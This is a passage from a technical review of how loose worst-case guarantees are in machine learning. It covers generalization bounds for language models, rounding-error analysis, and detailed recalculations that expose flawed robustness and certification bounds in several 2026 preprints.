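Averaging only across regions barely lowered the bound, presumably because nearly every region contained at least one mistake. The bound fell below 1 only when an average also replaced the worst case within each region. The classifiers' test errors were between 16% and 30%. Than and colleagues had to estimate the key quantities from 50,000 validation images, so even the lower figures are estimates of the bounds, not certified limits.

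The vacuous worst-region bound still followed the classifiers' accuracy closely, with a correlation of −0.967. Apart from an allowance for sample size, the bound is the training error plus a robustness term, which was at its maximum of 1 for every classifier. The classifier with the highest training error, 21.2%, therefore had a bound of 1.212. Because the robustness term didn't vary, it cannot have contributed to the correlation, so the correlation is not a good reason to trust the bound.

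### What the current bounds for language models limit

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its usual error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Log loss has no maximum, since that probability can be arbitrarily close to 0, so researchers compare their bounds with the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that loss is log₂ 50,257, or about 15.62 bits.

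*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies this standard to two small models. Its bound depends on the number of active features in a dictionary and not on the number of parameters:

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss (bits) | Bound (bits) | Uniform guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
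| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound for GPT-2 Small went from vacuous to non-vacuous when the calibration sample grew, although the model's measured loss stayed the same. Guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens would give a loss of 14.84 bits, and guessing among about 165 would give 7.37 bits. The bound rules out a model that has learned nothing, but not one that has learned very little.

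Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get tighter bounds than earlier work by finding a shorter description of the model. They train a second model, the student, on text it generates. At each step the student produces numbered candidates using a random generator with a known starting point, and a teacher model picks one. The description records only the number of each chosen candidate, which takes few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. Anyone with the student's starting weights and this list of numbers can rebuild the trained student.

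Qiu and colleagues put the length of the model's description into a PAC-Bayes bound. For large models trained with the best balance of size and data, the description takes about one bit per parameter, whereas the previous best bounds relied on storing each parameter in 4 bits. For billion-parameter models, the new bound is tighter than a 4-bit bound would be even if 4-bit storage caused no error. With the best balance of size and data, the certified gap between training loss and loss on new text shrinks as a power of the model's size.

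These bounds apply to the student, an approximate copy of the teacher. Earlier bounds had a similar restriction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) observes that a well-known bound for the Llama 2 models holds for versions that store each parameter in 2 bits, and not necessarily for the originals that people use. Such a bound doesn't apply to the original model until someone shows how the two models' errors are related.

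If the compressed model gets at most 20% of new cases wrong and the original gives a different answer on at most 3% of new cases, the original gets at most 23% wrong. This argument works for error rates but not for log loss, because a single very confident mistake can make the log loss arbitrarily large.

Some bounds cover only a small part of the system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) concerns the choice of a prompt for a given task. A counting bound is too loose here as well, because there are so many possible prompts. For a prompt of 20 tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 using 100 examples, the square root in the bound is about 1.05 (with δ at 0.025). A prior that favours plausible prompts can reduce this. If the chosen prompt's negative log-probability is 60 nats under a language model, compared with 216 under a uniform prior, the square root falls to 0.56.

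Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, bound the generalization gap for a small classifier that detects hate speech from a language model's output. Their method calculates a range containing every set of weights that training could produce if someone swapped a few training examples. If the loss varies little over that range, the classifier cannot depend much on any particular example. The resulting bound applies to the average gap over possible training sets, not to the gap of a particular trained classifier.

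The same work compares this approach with two older ones. Formulas for how strongly training depends on single examples give vacuous bounds even for small networks. Numerical estimates give lower values, but one of them repeatedly fell below the gap it was meant to bound. This meets the condition e > U in the opening table, so that estimate can't serve as a guarantee.

Sometimes a bound's premises look doubtful before anything is measured. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) gives bounds for models that check the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. It assumes that the output of the program supplying the training labels changes gradually as a step changes, but that program outputs only 0 or 1. The paper's figures also conflict. It describes the bound on one mathematics benchmark as 1.5 times the measured error, but the accuracies it reports imply a bound of 20.2% and a measured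 error of 17.9%, a ratio of 1.13.

We would learn little about corruption from even a sound and tight generalization bound, because such a bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. An adversary who writes inputs to cause harm violates that assumption.

### Using a loose bound to see how error grows

A bound can be far too high and still be useful, as long as nobody relies on its value. The clearest examples come from the study of rounding errors in computer arithmetic. James Wilkinson, who founded the modern form of this analysis, thought the bound itself was usually the least important part. He saw the analysis mainly as a way to expose instabilities in a method of calculation so that people could find a better one.

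Half precision, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, rounds each result with a relative error of at most u = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.05%. Multiplying 1,001 numbers together takes n = 1,000 roundings. If every rounding has the maximum error in the same direction, the errors add up to about nu, or 49%. The full form of the classical bound, nu/(1 − nu), gives 95%. At 2,048 roundings, nu reaches 1, so the formula no longer gives a limit.

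In practice many of the errors cancel. Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (2019), proved a bound that grows like √n·u, assuming the rounding errors are independent and average zero. For the 1,000 roundings, √n·u is about 1.5%. The error stays below four times that, or about 6%, with a probability above 99.9%.

If the number of roundings n quadruples, the bound nu quadruples and the bound √n·u doubles, so measuring the error at several values of n shows which formula it follows. The bounds' values don't matter for this, but the trend has to match the measurements over the range of interest. The bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested fail this requirement. The old counting bound has an absurd value but does rather better, because it shrinks like m^−0.5 and the test error shrank like m^−0.43.

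A loose bound can also show which of two designs is unstable. Suppose a program adds up 4,096 ones in half precision. If it keeps a running total, some numbers go through as many as 4,095 additions, and nu is about 200%. If it adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 12 additions, and nu is 0.6%.

The running total fails because half precision can represent only even numbers above 2,048, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 and every later addition has no effect. The program returns half the correct total, while adding in pairs gives exactly 4,096. The worst-case figure of 200% was useless as a limit, but it pointed to the right design. The probabilistic formula would have been misleading here, since √n·u is only about 3%. Its premise fails because all the errors go in the same direction.

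Comparing two designs by their bounds is fair only if both bounds come from the same kind of analysis. Otherwise, one bound may be higher only because its proof is cruder. In a fair comparison, a higher bound is a reason to suspect that design, but a test has to confirm the suspicion.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a loose bound in a similarly modest way. An AI agent that does machine-learning research can consult the same validation data so often that its results become unreliable. In the experiment, the agent must describe its solution in a short message, and a second procedure re-creates the model from that message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10,000 validation examples, the counting argument limits the gap to about 0.23 for messages of up to 100 tokens and about 0.12 for up to 25. The paper describes the bound as loose and applies it only to the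 re-created model. It varies the length limit to test how short the description can be before performance suffers.

### Using a weak limit as a backup

One use does depend on the bound's value. A weak bound on the probability of failure can support confidence early in a system's operation, provided that the bound is certain and below 1. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, described this use in June 2025 at a workshop of IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group on dependable computing.

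An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the developers have a good argument that their system practically never fails, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong and nothing else limits the damage, the system might fail every time. Now suppose that a separate proof limits the probability of failure to 10% per use, whether or not the main argument is right. If failures on different uses are independent, the greatest possible chance of at least one failure is:

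| Number of uses | Without the backup limit | With the backup limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 5.0% |

For a user who can accept a 1% chance of failure on the first use, neither piece of evidence is enough alone, because the main argument leaves a 5% chance and the bound only limits it to 10%. Together they bring the chance down to 0.5%. With a vacuous bound, it would have stayed at 5%.

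The benefit is almost gone after 50 uses, but by then the system has a track record. A system that fails in 10% of uses would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 uses without a failure. A much lower failure rate could still go unnoticed, so the track record does not replace the main argument.

The backup limit has to apply to the conditions in which people use the system, including any corruption that occurs there. It also has to rest on different premises from the main argument, or both may fail together. And it has to be almost certain to hold. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds, for example, hold with a probability of 96.5%. If the backup limit held with only that probability, and the remaining 3.5% fell entirely in cases where the main argument is wrong, the chance of failure on the first use could be as high as 3.65%.

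## What does the ratio hide in published results?

A figure like "4% of worst-case" combines a theorem, an experiment and a choice of constants. Readers can separate these when a paper includes the details behind the figure. Agboola's March 2026 preprint on Latent Posterior Factors gives nearly all of them, including the formulas, the measured values and the checks on the assumptions, so it is worth examining closely.

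### How Latent Posterior Factors combines evidence

The system makes one prediction from several pieces of evidence. It might read a handful of documents about a company, for example, and put the company in one of three compliance classes. A neural network reads each item separately and turns it into a factor, which is a set of probabilities for the classes. Each factor also gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the network is less sure how to interpret the item. The system then multiplies the factors:

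P(y) ∝ Φ₁(y)^w₁ × Φ₂(y)^w₂ × … × Φ_K(y)^w_K

K is the number of items, Φᵢ(y) is the probability that item i gives to class y, and wᵢ is the weight of item i. The sign ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two items with full weight give the classes probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The combined prediction is more confident than either item because multiplying the probabilities makes items that agree reinforce each other. Multiplication also means that a single confident but false item can strongly influence the result.

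Agboola's Theorem 5 limits how far the prediction can move when somebody replaces a fraction f of the items, rounded down to a whole number. If each altered factor moves by at most δ in L1 distance, then with high probability:

L1 change in the prediction ≤ C · f · δ · √K

C is a constant that depends on the largest weight and on how sharply the network responds to its input. The limit's main appeal is that it grows with √K, so ten times as much evidence raises it only 3.16-fold instead of tenfold.

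The test used 100 synthetic companies, with ten trials at each of six values of f. Agboola set δ to 1 and described this as complete replacement of the altered items. The results were as follows:

| Fraction altered (f) | Measured L1 change | Bound | Measured change / bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.316 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.115 | 1.265 | 9% |
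| 0.3 | 0.115 | 1.897 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 3.162 | 4% |

Agboola gives "4% of worst-case" as the result for all corruption levels, but that figure appears only in the last row. The measured change is almost flat from f = 0.2 to f = 0.5, while the bound grows 2.5-fold, so the ratio looks best where the corruption is heaviest. In a plot of the inverse ratio, the bound divided by the measured change, the value reaches 6 × 10⁷ at f = 0.1. Agboola takes this as confirmation, in the caption, that the bound is highly conservative.

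### Recalculating the table

The ceiling for an L1 distance is 2, so the bound of 3.162 is vacuous. With the printed constants, the formula passes 2 once f reaches about 32%. The "worst case" in "4% of worst-case" is thus something that no system could do. (This is a new calculation from the printed numbers, and so are the other figures in the analysis of this preprint that are not credited to Agboola.)

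The ratio of 6 × 10⁷ is odd because the measured change at f = 0.1 is zero to three decimals. Programmers often replace a zero with a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero, and dividing the bound of 0.632 by 10⁻⁸ gives 6.3 × 10⁷. If that happened here, the ratio would also be largest at f = 0.1, since that is the highest bound with a measured change of zero. This is an inference, but if it is right, the most impressive number in the preprint comes from the constant and has nothing to do with robustness.

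The zeros may have occurred because no items were altered. Agboola used at most five items per company in the main experiments. With K = 5, rounding f·K down gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 altered items for the five non-zero values of f. These counts fit the measured changes of 0, 0, 0.115, 0.115 and 0.122 well, including the repeated 0.115. However, the bounds fit K = 10 and C = 2, and the discussion of the table also uses K = 10. The test seems to have altered items in sets of five while the bounds were for sets of ten, but the printed numbers are not enough to confirm this.

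If so, the heaviest corruption replaced two of the five items, which is 40% of the evidence rather than half. The test also had only two settings that could contradict the theorem, f = 0.2 and f = 0.3, and both altered just one item. At f = 0.05 and f = 0.1, nothing was altered. At f = 0.5, the bound was above the ceiling, so every possible system would have passed.

### A premise that fails

The theorem assumes that every factor gives every class a probability of at least 1 divided by twice the number of classes, which is 1/6 (about 0.167) for three classes. Agboola checks this on 1,000 random cases, reports a minimum of 0.01, and writes that 0.01 is greater than 1/6. It is smaller, so the check does not confirm the assumption.

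Another published figure shows that the premise fails. In a separate experiment on 100 companies, the factors had an average entropy of 0.158 bits. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes, and it is 0 when one class has all of it. If all three probabilities were at least 1/6, as the theorem requires, the entropy would be at least 1.25 bits. A factor of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.158 bits, so the typical factor put far more probability on one class than the theorem allows.

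This also undermines the choice of δ = 1. If the premise held, the three minimums would take up half of the probability, and only the other half could move between classes. Two factors could then differ by at most 1, so δ = 1 would correctly describe complete replacement. With a minimum of 0.01, a replacement can move 0.97 of the probability, for a distance of 1.94. Using δ = 1.94 raises the bound at f = 0.2 from 1.265 to 2.45, and the bound becomes vacuous in every row where the prediction moved at all.

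A well-chosen replacement can change the prediction by more than the printed bound. Suppose a company has five items with full weight. Three strongly favour class A, with factors of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and two favour class B just as strongly. The system predicts A with a probability of 99%. If an adversary replaces one of the three items that favour A with one that favours B just as strongly, the system predicts B with a probability of 99%. The L1 change is 1.96, compared with the printed bound of 1.265 for f = 0.2.

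Averages can hide cases like this, though evidence this divided may be rare and the theorem allows a small probability of failure. If six of the 100 companies were reversed in this way and the other 94 did not change, the mean L1 change would be 0.118, which lies between the values in the table. Agboola gives a standard deviation of 0.008, which would rule out this explanation if it were calculated across companies, but not if it were calculated across the ten trials. The preprint does not specify which.

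### The step from K to √K

The theorem would have a problem even if all its premises held. The proof first bounds the change in the product of the factors by a constant times f·K·δ, so the damage can grow in proportion to the number of altered items. It then replaces K with √K by assuming that the items are independent given the true class. Independent errors that average zero, such as rounding errors, largely cancel, but an adversary would choose errors that all push in the same direction, which the independence of the original evidence doesn't prevent.

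A small example shows that the step is wrong. Suppose there are 100 items and two classes, and every factor is (0.5, 0.5) with full weight. The prediction is also (0.5, 0.5). If ten of the factors change to (0.55, 0.45), each of those ten moves by an L1 distance of 0.1, so f = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and √K = 10. With C = 2, the theorem limits the change in the prediction to 0.2.

Multiplying the factors gives odds of (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the first class. The new prediction is about (0.88, 0.12), and the L1 change is 0.76, nearly four times the limit. Every probability in the example is above the required minimum of 1/4 for two classes.

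Choosing a larger C doesn't help. Suppose the adversary moves one of the K factors to (0.55, 0.45). The prediction also becomes (0.55, 0.45), so it moves by 0.1 however many items there are, and with only one altered item there are no other errors to cancel the shift. Since f is 1/K, the theorem's limit is 0.1 × C/√K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows. The limit holds only if C is at least √K, but then C has to grow with K and the result is no longer a √K bound.

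The theorem is false and one of its premises fails on the preprint's own data, but the measured change was still only 4% of the bound, so the comparison in the table could not have revealed these errors. A small ratio can occur despite large errors in the mathematics or large gaps in the test. A valid bound for this system would have to add up the influence of every altered item, as certificates for corrupted evidence do.

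### The other bounds in the preprint

Agboola proves seven theorems and reports a similar comparison for most of them. Some of the bounds follow from the printed formulas and some do not:

| Comparison | Measured | Printed bound | Bound from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, average of ten items | 0.185 | 1.034 | 1.52 |
| Calibration error, one item | 0.347 | 24.28 | at most 1.55 |
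| Calibration error, 20 items | 0.192 | 5.43 | at most 0.35 |
| Sampling error in a factor, 16 samples | 0.053 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Gap between training and test loss | 0.0085 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

The calibration bound in the first row is the calibration error of single items, 0.140, plus C divided by the square root of the effective number of items, which Agboola takes to be 5. The total, 1.034, exceeds the maximum possible calibration error of 1, yet the preprint reports the result as verified with an 82% margin. The C used here is 2.0, an estimate from the experiment. The theorem's formula, √(2 ln 120), gives about 3.09, although the preprint gives 2.42. With 3.09, the bound drops below 1 only if there are at least 13 effective items. A plot of the same experiment also shows bounds of 0.772 and 0.459, which would be informative, but the headline comparison uses 1.034.

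The second and third rows come from a theorem about how much evidence the system needs. All eight bounds in that test are between 5 and 25, at least five times the ceiling. They match 24.28/√K, but the theorem's formula gives a constant of at most about 1.55, if the failure probability is 5% as in the calibration theorem. The formula contains the standard deviation of the factors' probabilities, which limits the constant because it can be at most 0.5 for numbers between 0 and 1. The printed bounds are therefore at least 15 times too high by that formula. For 20 items, this probable mistake makes the result look better by lowering the ratio from more than 50% to about 4%.

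A vacuous bound can still show how an error changes, but this one gets the trend wrong. The bound falls 4.5-fold between one item and 20, while the measured error falls only 1.8-fold and stays at 0.192 from seven items onwards. According to the formula, 240 items should bring the calibration error down to 0.1, but Agboola's fitted curve levels off at 0.120, so no amount of evidence would be enough.

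The bounds in the last two rows are better supported. The sampling bound limits the error from estimating a factor with a finite number of random draws. It follows from a standard inequality and is well below its ceiling of 1. The bound on the gap between training and test loss follows from the printed formula. It depends on a count of 1,335 effective parameters out of about 2,800, but using all 2,800 would raise it only to 0.267. In both cases, comparing the bound with the measured value is a reasonable check on the code, but neither bound concerns corruption.

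### "88% performance"

The preprint's abstract describes the corruption result as "maintaining 88% performance" when an adversary replaces half of the evidence. The figure appears to be 1 minus the L1 change of 0.122, or 0.878. But L1 change does not measure performance. A change of 0.122 means that 6.1% of the probability moved to other classes, which could alter many of the decisions or none.

In a summary table, Agboola compares this "12% L1" with about 50% for a baseline that averages the evidence, and concludes that the new system is four times more robust. It isn't clear what the 50% measures. Agboola also states that the baseline's theoretical damage grows in proportion to f·K. If the baseline averages the factors, this is far too pessimistic. Altering a fraction f of the factors by at most δ each moves their average by at most f·δ, however many factors there are. With half of the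 factors altered, the limit is 0.5 if δ = 1, and 1 if the replacements can be arbitrary. The simple average therefore has a better guarantee than the one in the preprint.

In the limitations section, Agboola describes the bounds as conservative and notes that most of the data are synthetic. Agboola also concedes more than once that simple averaging is better calibrated in practice, with an error of 0.036 against the new system's 0.186 for five items. The case for the new system rests on its formal guarantees, which Agboola argues are essential in high-stakes uses. The faults in those guarantees are therefore more serious than they would be in a paper that relied on its measurements.

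### Larger ratios and a more careful reading

*Measurement-Budget Allocation in Quantum Learning with Finite-Shot Generalization Guarantees* (Catak, 2026) reports bounds that are 94 to 463 times the measured gap and draws nearly the opposite conclusion from them.

The work concerns classifiers that run on quantum computers. Each run of such a classifier returns only a 0 or a 1, so estimating a probability takes many runs, which researchers call shots. An experimenter who can afford B runs in total has to divide them between n training examples and S shots for each, with n × S = B. Catak proves an upper limit on how much worse the classifier can do on new data than its estimated training error suggests:

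gap ≤ 2√(d/n) + √[ln(4n/δ)/2S] + √[ln(2/δ)/2n]

Here δ is the allowed probability that the limit fails, and d is 2 to the power of the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The first term reflects the limited number of examples, and the second reflects the limited number of shots. With two qubits, 55 examples, 18 shots and δ = 0.05, the terms are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.18, for a total of about 1.21, compared with a measured gap of 0.016.

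The error measure in these experiments runs from 0 to 1, so no gap can exceed 1, but all six bounds in Catak's comparison do. The bound held in every test, though Catak writes that the absence of violations "says nothing about the practical utility of the bound". The experiments used at most 2,000 runs, and a separate table shows that the bound would become informative with larger budgets. It falls to 0.83 with two qubits and 5,000 runs, and to 0.93 with four qubits and 10,000 runs.

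The ratio also depends on how it is averaged. Catak computed a ratio for each of nine datasets and then averaged them, leaving out gaps below 0.001. A few datasets with almost no gap can dominate an average of ratios. Dividing the bound by the average gap instead would lower the result from 94 to about 70 at the low end, and from 463 to about 290 at the high end.

Catak still uses the bound to plan experiments. For a fixed budget of runs, more examples mean fewer shots for each, so the first term of the formula falls while the second rises. The resulting rule chooses the number of examples that minimizes their total. For two qubits and 1,000 runs, it recommends 53 examples with about 18 shots each. Multiplying the whole bound by a constant would not change this recommendation.

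The recommendation can be wrong if the terms are too high by different factors. Catak found the predicted minimum in the measured gap when using an error measure that is distorted by having too few shots. But in five of the six settings, the best number of examples tried was about half the recommended number or less. The rule recommended too many examples because its term for them was too pessimistic. With the error measure used in the main experiments, the gap had no such minimum. The rule protects against the worst case but doesn't reliably find the best design for these classifiers, which is also how Catak interprets it.

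### "100% validity"

Some papers count the settings in which a bound held. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. For a simplified type of language model, they bound the average error under the worst shift in the tasks, where ρ is the size of the shift:

worst-case error ≤ normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

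N is the number of examples, d the number of input variables and m a measure of the model's capacity. They tried three values of m, three of N and 21 of ρ, which makes 189 settings. The simulated error stayed below the bound in all of them, which they report as "100% validity".

This shows that the simulation did not contradict the theorem, but the count of 189 makes the test sound more demanding than it was. In nine of the settings ρ is zero, so there is no shift and the two middle terms vanish. The others are neighbouring points on smooth curves, so they are not independent chances for the bound to fail.

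Zhang and colleagues also describe the bound as reasonably tight for moderate shifts, with an average relative gap of 36% to 74%. The simulation behind these figures averaged the error over 500 tasks and ten random seeds, which is appropriate because the theorem concerns the average error under the worst shift. But calling the shifts "adversarial perturbations" does not establish that they were the worst ones. If they weren't, the bound may be tighter than reported, and the models are less robust than the simulation suggests.

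The researchers also tested 21 real language models. They flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still got at least 70% of answers right. They call this a qualitative stress test because the theorem doesn't cover this kind of shift. They tested shares of up to 50% but report that one model tolerated 60%. Either the 60% figure is an extrapolation or the stated range is wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to use the figure as a safety limit.

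### A flattering ratio close to 1

A ratio near 1 between measured error and bound is informative only if the bound is sound. Rahman and Alsharari report that their bound for models that check steps of reasoning is 1.5 to 2.3 times the measured error, with an average of 1.9, which would be remarkably tight for a bound of this kind. But their tables show that these ratios do not use the bound in their theorem.

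The theorem adds several nonnegative terms to the training error, including the divergence between the training and test tasks, so the bound must be at least as large as the divergence. In the paper's table, however, the bound is 0.252 when the divergence is 0.30, and 0.235 when the divergence is 0.25. Both bounds are smaller than the divergence. Raising the divergence by 0.25 should raise the bound by at least 0.25, but the bound rises by only 0.084.

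The explanation may be two weights, α and β, which Rahman and Alsharari tune to get the lowest bound. The weights multiply terms for the divergence and the model's sensitivity, and they don't appear in the theorem. A weight below 1 gives a smaller number, but the proof no longer shows that the error stays below that number.

Another table shows the effect of removing terms from the bound one at a time. Removing a term that cannot be negative should lower the bound and bring it closer to the measured error, which was the same throughout. Instead, removing the term for wrong training labels widened the gap from 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. We therefore cannot use the comparison to judge how tight the theorem is. At most, it shows that some tuned formula gives numbers a little above the errors in these tests.

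### A margin that depends on 15 multiplications

The slack ratio of 0.53 that Wang and colleagues report for a locked network (a distance of 0.51 out of a permitted 0.96) looked more like a real safety margin than the others. The permitted distance comes from a formula:

permitted distance = tolerance / (B_σ^(L−1) × B_θ^(L−1) × B_x)

L is the number of layers and B_x is the largest size of an input. B_θ is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can amplify their input, and B_σ is the largest such factor for the simple function that follows each layer. The theorem requires these maximums, but the researchers had only estimates based on averages.

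In a network with 16 layers, B_θ enters the formula 15 times, so small errors in estimating it compound. If the true maximum is 4.3% above the estimate, the permitted distance falls from 0.96 to 0.51, which eliminates the margin.

The theorem also has a flaw in its proof. The proof shows that the outputs stay within the tolerance if the distances moved by each layer's weights add up to less than the permitted distance. The theorem and the test use the overall distance instead, which is smaller than the sum whenever more than one layer changes.

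A network with two weights shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies an input of 1 by both weights, both equal to 1. All the constants in the formula are then 1, so the permitted distance equals the tolerance. If both weights fall to 0.9, the overall distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. Under the theorem, the output should change by no more than that, but it drops from 1 to 0.81, a change of 0.19.

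With 16 layers, the sum can be up to four times the overall distance, so a measured distance of 0.51 could correspond to a sum of about 2, twice the permitted distance. The adapted networks kept their accuracy to within 2% of fully retrained ones. That is good evidence that the method worked on these tasks, but it does not depend on the slack ratio.

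## Why do worst-case bounds on neural networks come out loose?

Wang and colleagues' formula for locked networks multiplies one constant 15 times because the proof works through the network one layer at a time. Most proofs about neural networks do the same, calculating the most harm each layer could cause and combining the results. Each step is correct, but the combined bound covers the case where every layer causes its maximum harm at once, and often no input makes that happen.

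### Multiplying the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If one layer amplifies changes at most 10-fold and the next also at most 10-fold, the two together amplify them at most 100-fold. In general:

constant of the network ≤ constant of layer 1 × constant of layer 2 × … × constant of the last layer

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Most networks apply a function called a ReLU after each such layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its constant is 1.

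Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse:

diag(0.1, 10) × diag(10, 0.1) = diag(1, 1)

Together the two layers return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. The product is too high because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches, and a single number per layer can't represent direction. With five such pairs in a row, the bound is 10¹⁰, even though the network doesn't amplify its input.

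A Lipschitz constant L can certify that a classifier's answer won't change under small corruptions of its input. The classifier computes a score for each class, and its margin is the top score minus the runner-up. Brau and colleagues show that if we measure corruptions by their overall length, the answer cannot change within a distance of margin/(√2 × L). A constant that is 100 times too high therefore makes this distance 100 times too small.

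A better estimate of L would not always help much, because some networks really are very sensitive. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The true value of L must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100.

Attention, the central operation in language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, so its output can get steeper without limit as the input grows, just as the slope of x² does. To get a finite bound, the analyst has to limit the size of the inputs or change the layer.

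### An early case: neurons that fail

*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) bounds how far a network's output can move when hardware failures make some of its neurons send only zeros. It calculates the bound by multiplying through the layers. Testing every case is infeasible because a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways.

One worst-case formula for the error caused by failed neurons starts by multiplying the number of failed neurons by the largest neuron output and the largest weight. For each later layer, it multiplies the error by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. An average-case version uses the average weight instead of the largest.

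Suppose five neurons fail, no output exceeds 1, the largest weight is 0.5, the average weight is 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 1. With no further layers, the formula that uses the largest weight gives 2.5 and the one that uses the average gives 0.5. If the failures happen two layers earlier, with 100 neurons in each later layer, the formulas give 6,250 and 50. The ratio between the two results grows from 5 to 125 because each added layer multiplies it by the ratio of the largest weight to the average.

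Part of such a gap is real. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested every combination of failures on small random ReLU networks. The most harmful failure did roughly 100 times as much damage on the worst input as on an average input.

The average-case formula gives a smaller value, but it isn't sound. It multiplies the average weights of successive layers, which is correct only if large weights into a neuron are not paired with large weights out of it. Suppose the second layer has two neurons. All the weights into and out of one are 1, and all the weights into and out of the other are 0. If a first-layer neuron with an output of 1 fails, the network's output changes by 1. The average weight is 0.5 in both places, so the formula gives a maximum change of only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The formula that uses the largest weight is looser because it also covers networks like this one.

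### Intervals and lost dependence

Interval bound propagation calculates with ranges instead of single amplification factors. It works as follows:

1. Replace each input with the interval of values that the corruption allows.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, calculate the midpoint as usual. To get the half-width, multiply the half-width of every input by the absolute value of its weight and add the results.
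3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval.
4. Repeat until the last layer. If every wrong class's score minus the right class's score must be below zero, the answer is certified.

For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 1 and 3, the interval for 2a − b has a midpoint of −1 and a half-width of 2, so it runs from −3 to 1. The ReLU maps this to the interval from 0 to 1.

These ranges are exact only because a and b vary independently. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives −2 to 2. A network can easily do something similar if one layer copies a value and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other.

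Mao and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small network whose two inputs range from −1 to 1. The wrong class's score minus the right class's score is never above −0.3, so the classifier is always right in this region. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 0.6 for this difference, so it cannot prove that the classifier is always right.

Mao and colleagues also give an exact formula for networks without ReLUs. If all inputs can move by ε, the true half-widths of the output ranges for two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ are |W₂W₁|ε, while interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. For example, take a layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Applying it twice gives (2a, 2b), so the true half-width is 2ε, but interval propagation gives 4ε. After five such pairs of layers, the true half-width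 is 32ε and interval propagation gives 1,024ε. This is why the bounds are so loose in deep untrained networks, where Mao and colleagues prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth.

Interval bounds and the Lipschitz product can be loose on different networks. Intervals are exact for the layers that multiply by 10 and 0.1, because those layers have no negative weights, so nothing cancels. The Lipschitz product is exact for the sum-and-difference layers, because each of them stretches every vector by the same factor, √2. An analyst who has both bounds for the same corruption can use the lower one.

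### Straight lines around a ReLU

A program can keep track of cancellation if it stores each quantity as a formula in the inputs instead of an interval. Then x − x is simply 0. This works as long as the formulas are linear, which a ReLU is not. Linear relaxation therefore encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

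Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and there is no error. Such a unit is called stable. All the error comes from unstable units, whose inputs can have either sign.

Consider two separate units that both compute ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and a later layer that subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. The methods give the following ranges:

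| Method | Range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear formulas, with x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 treated separately | exactly 0 |

The second row comes from subtracting the lower line with α = 1/2 from the upper line: (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. No other α gives a smaller limit. At x = 0, the relaxation allows the first unit to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 while the second is 0, although the two units are always equal.

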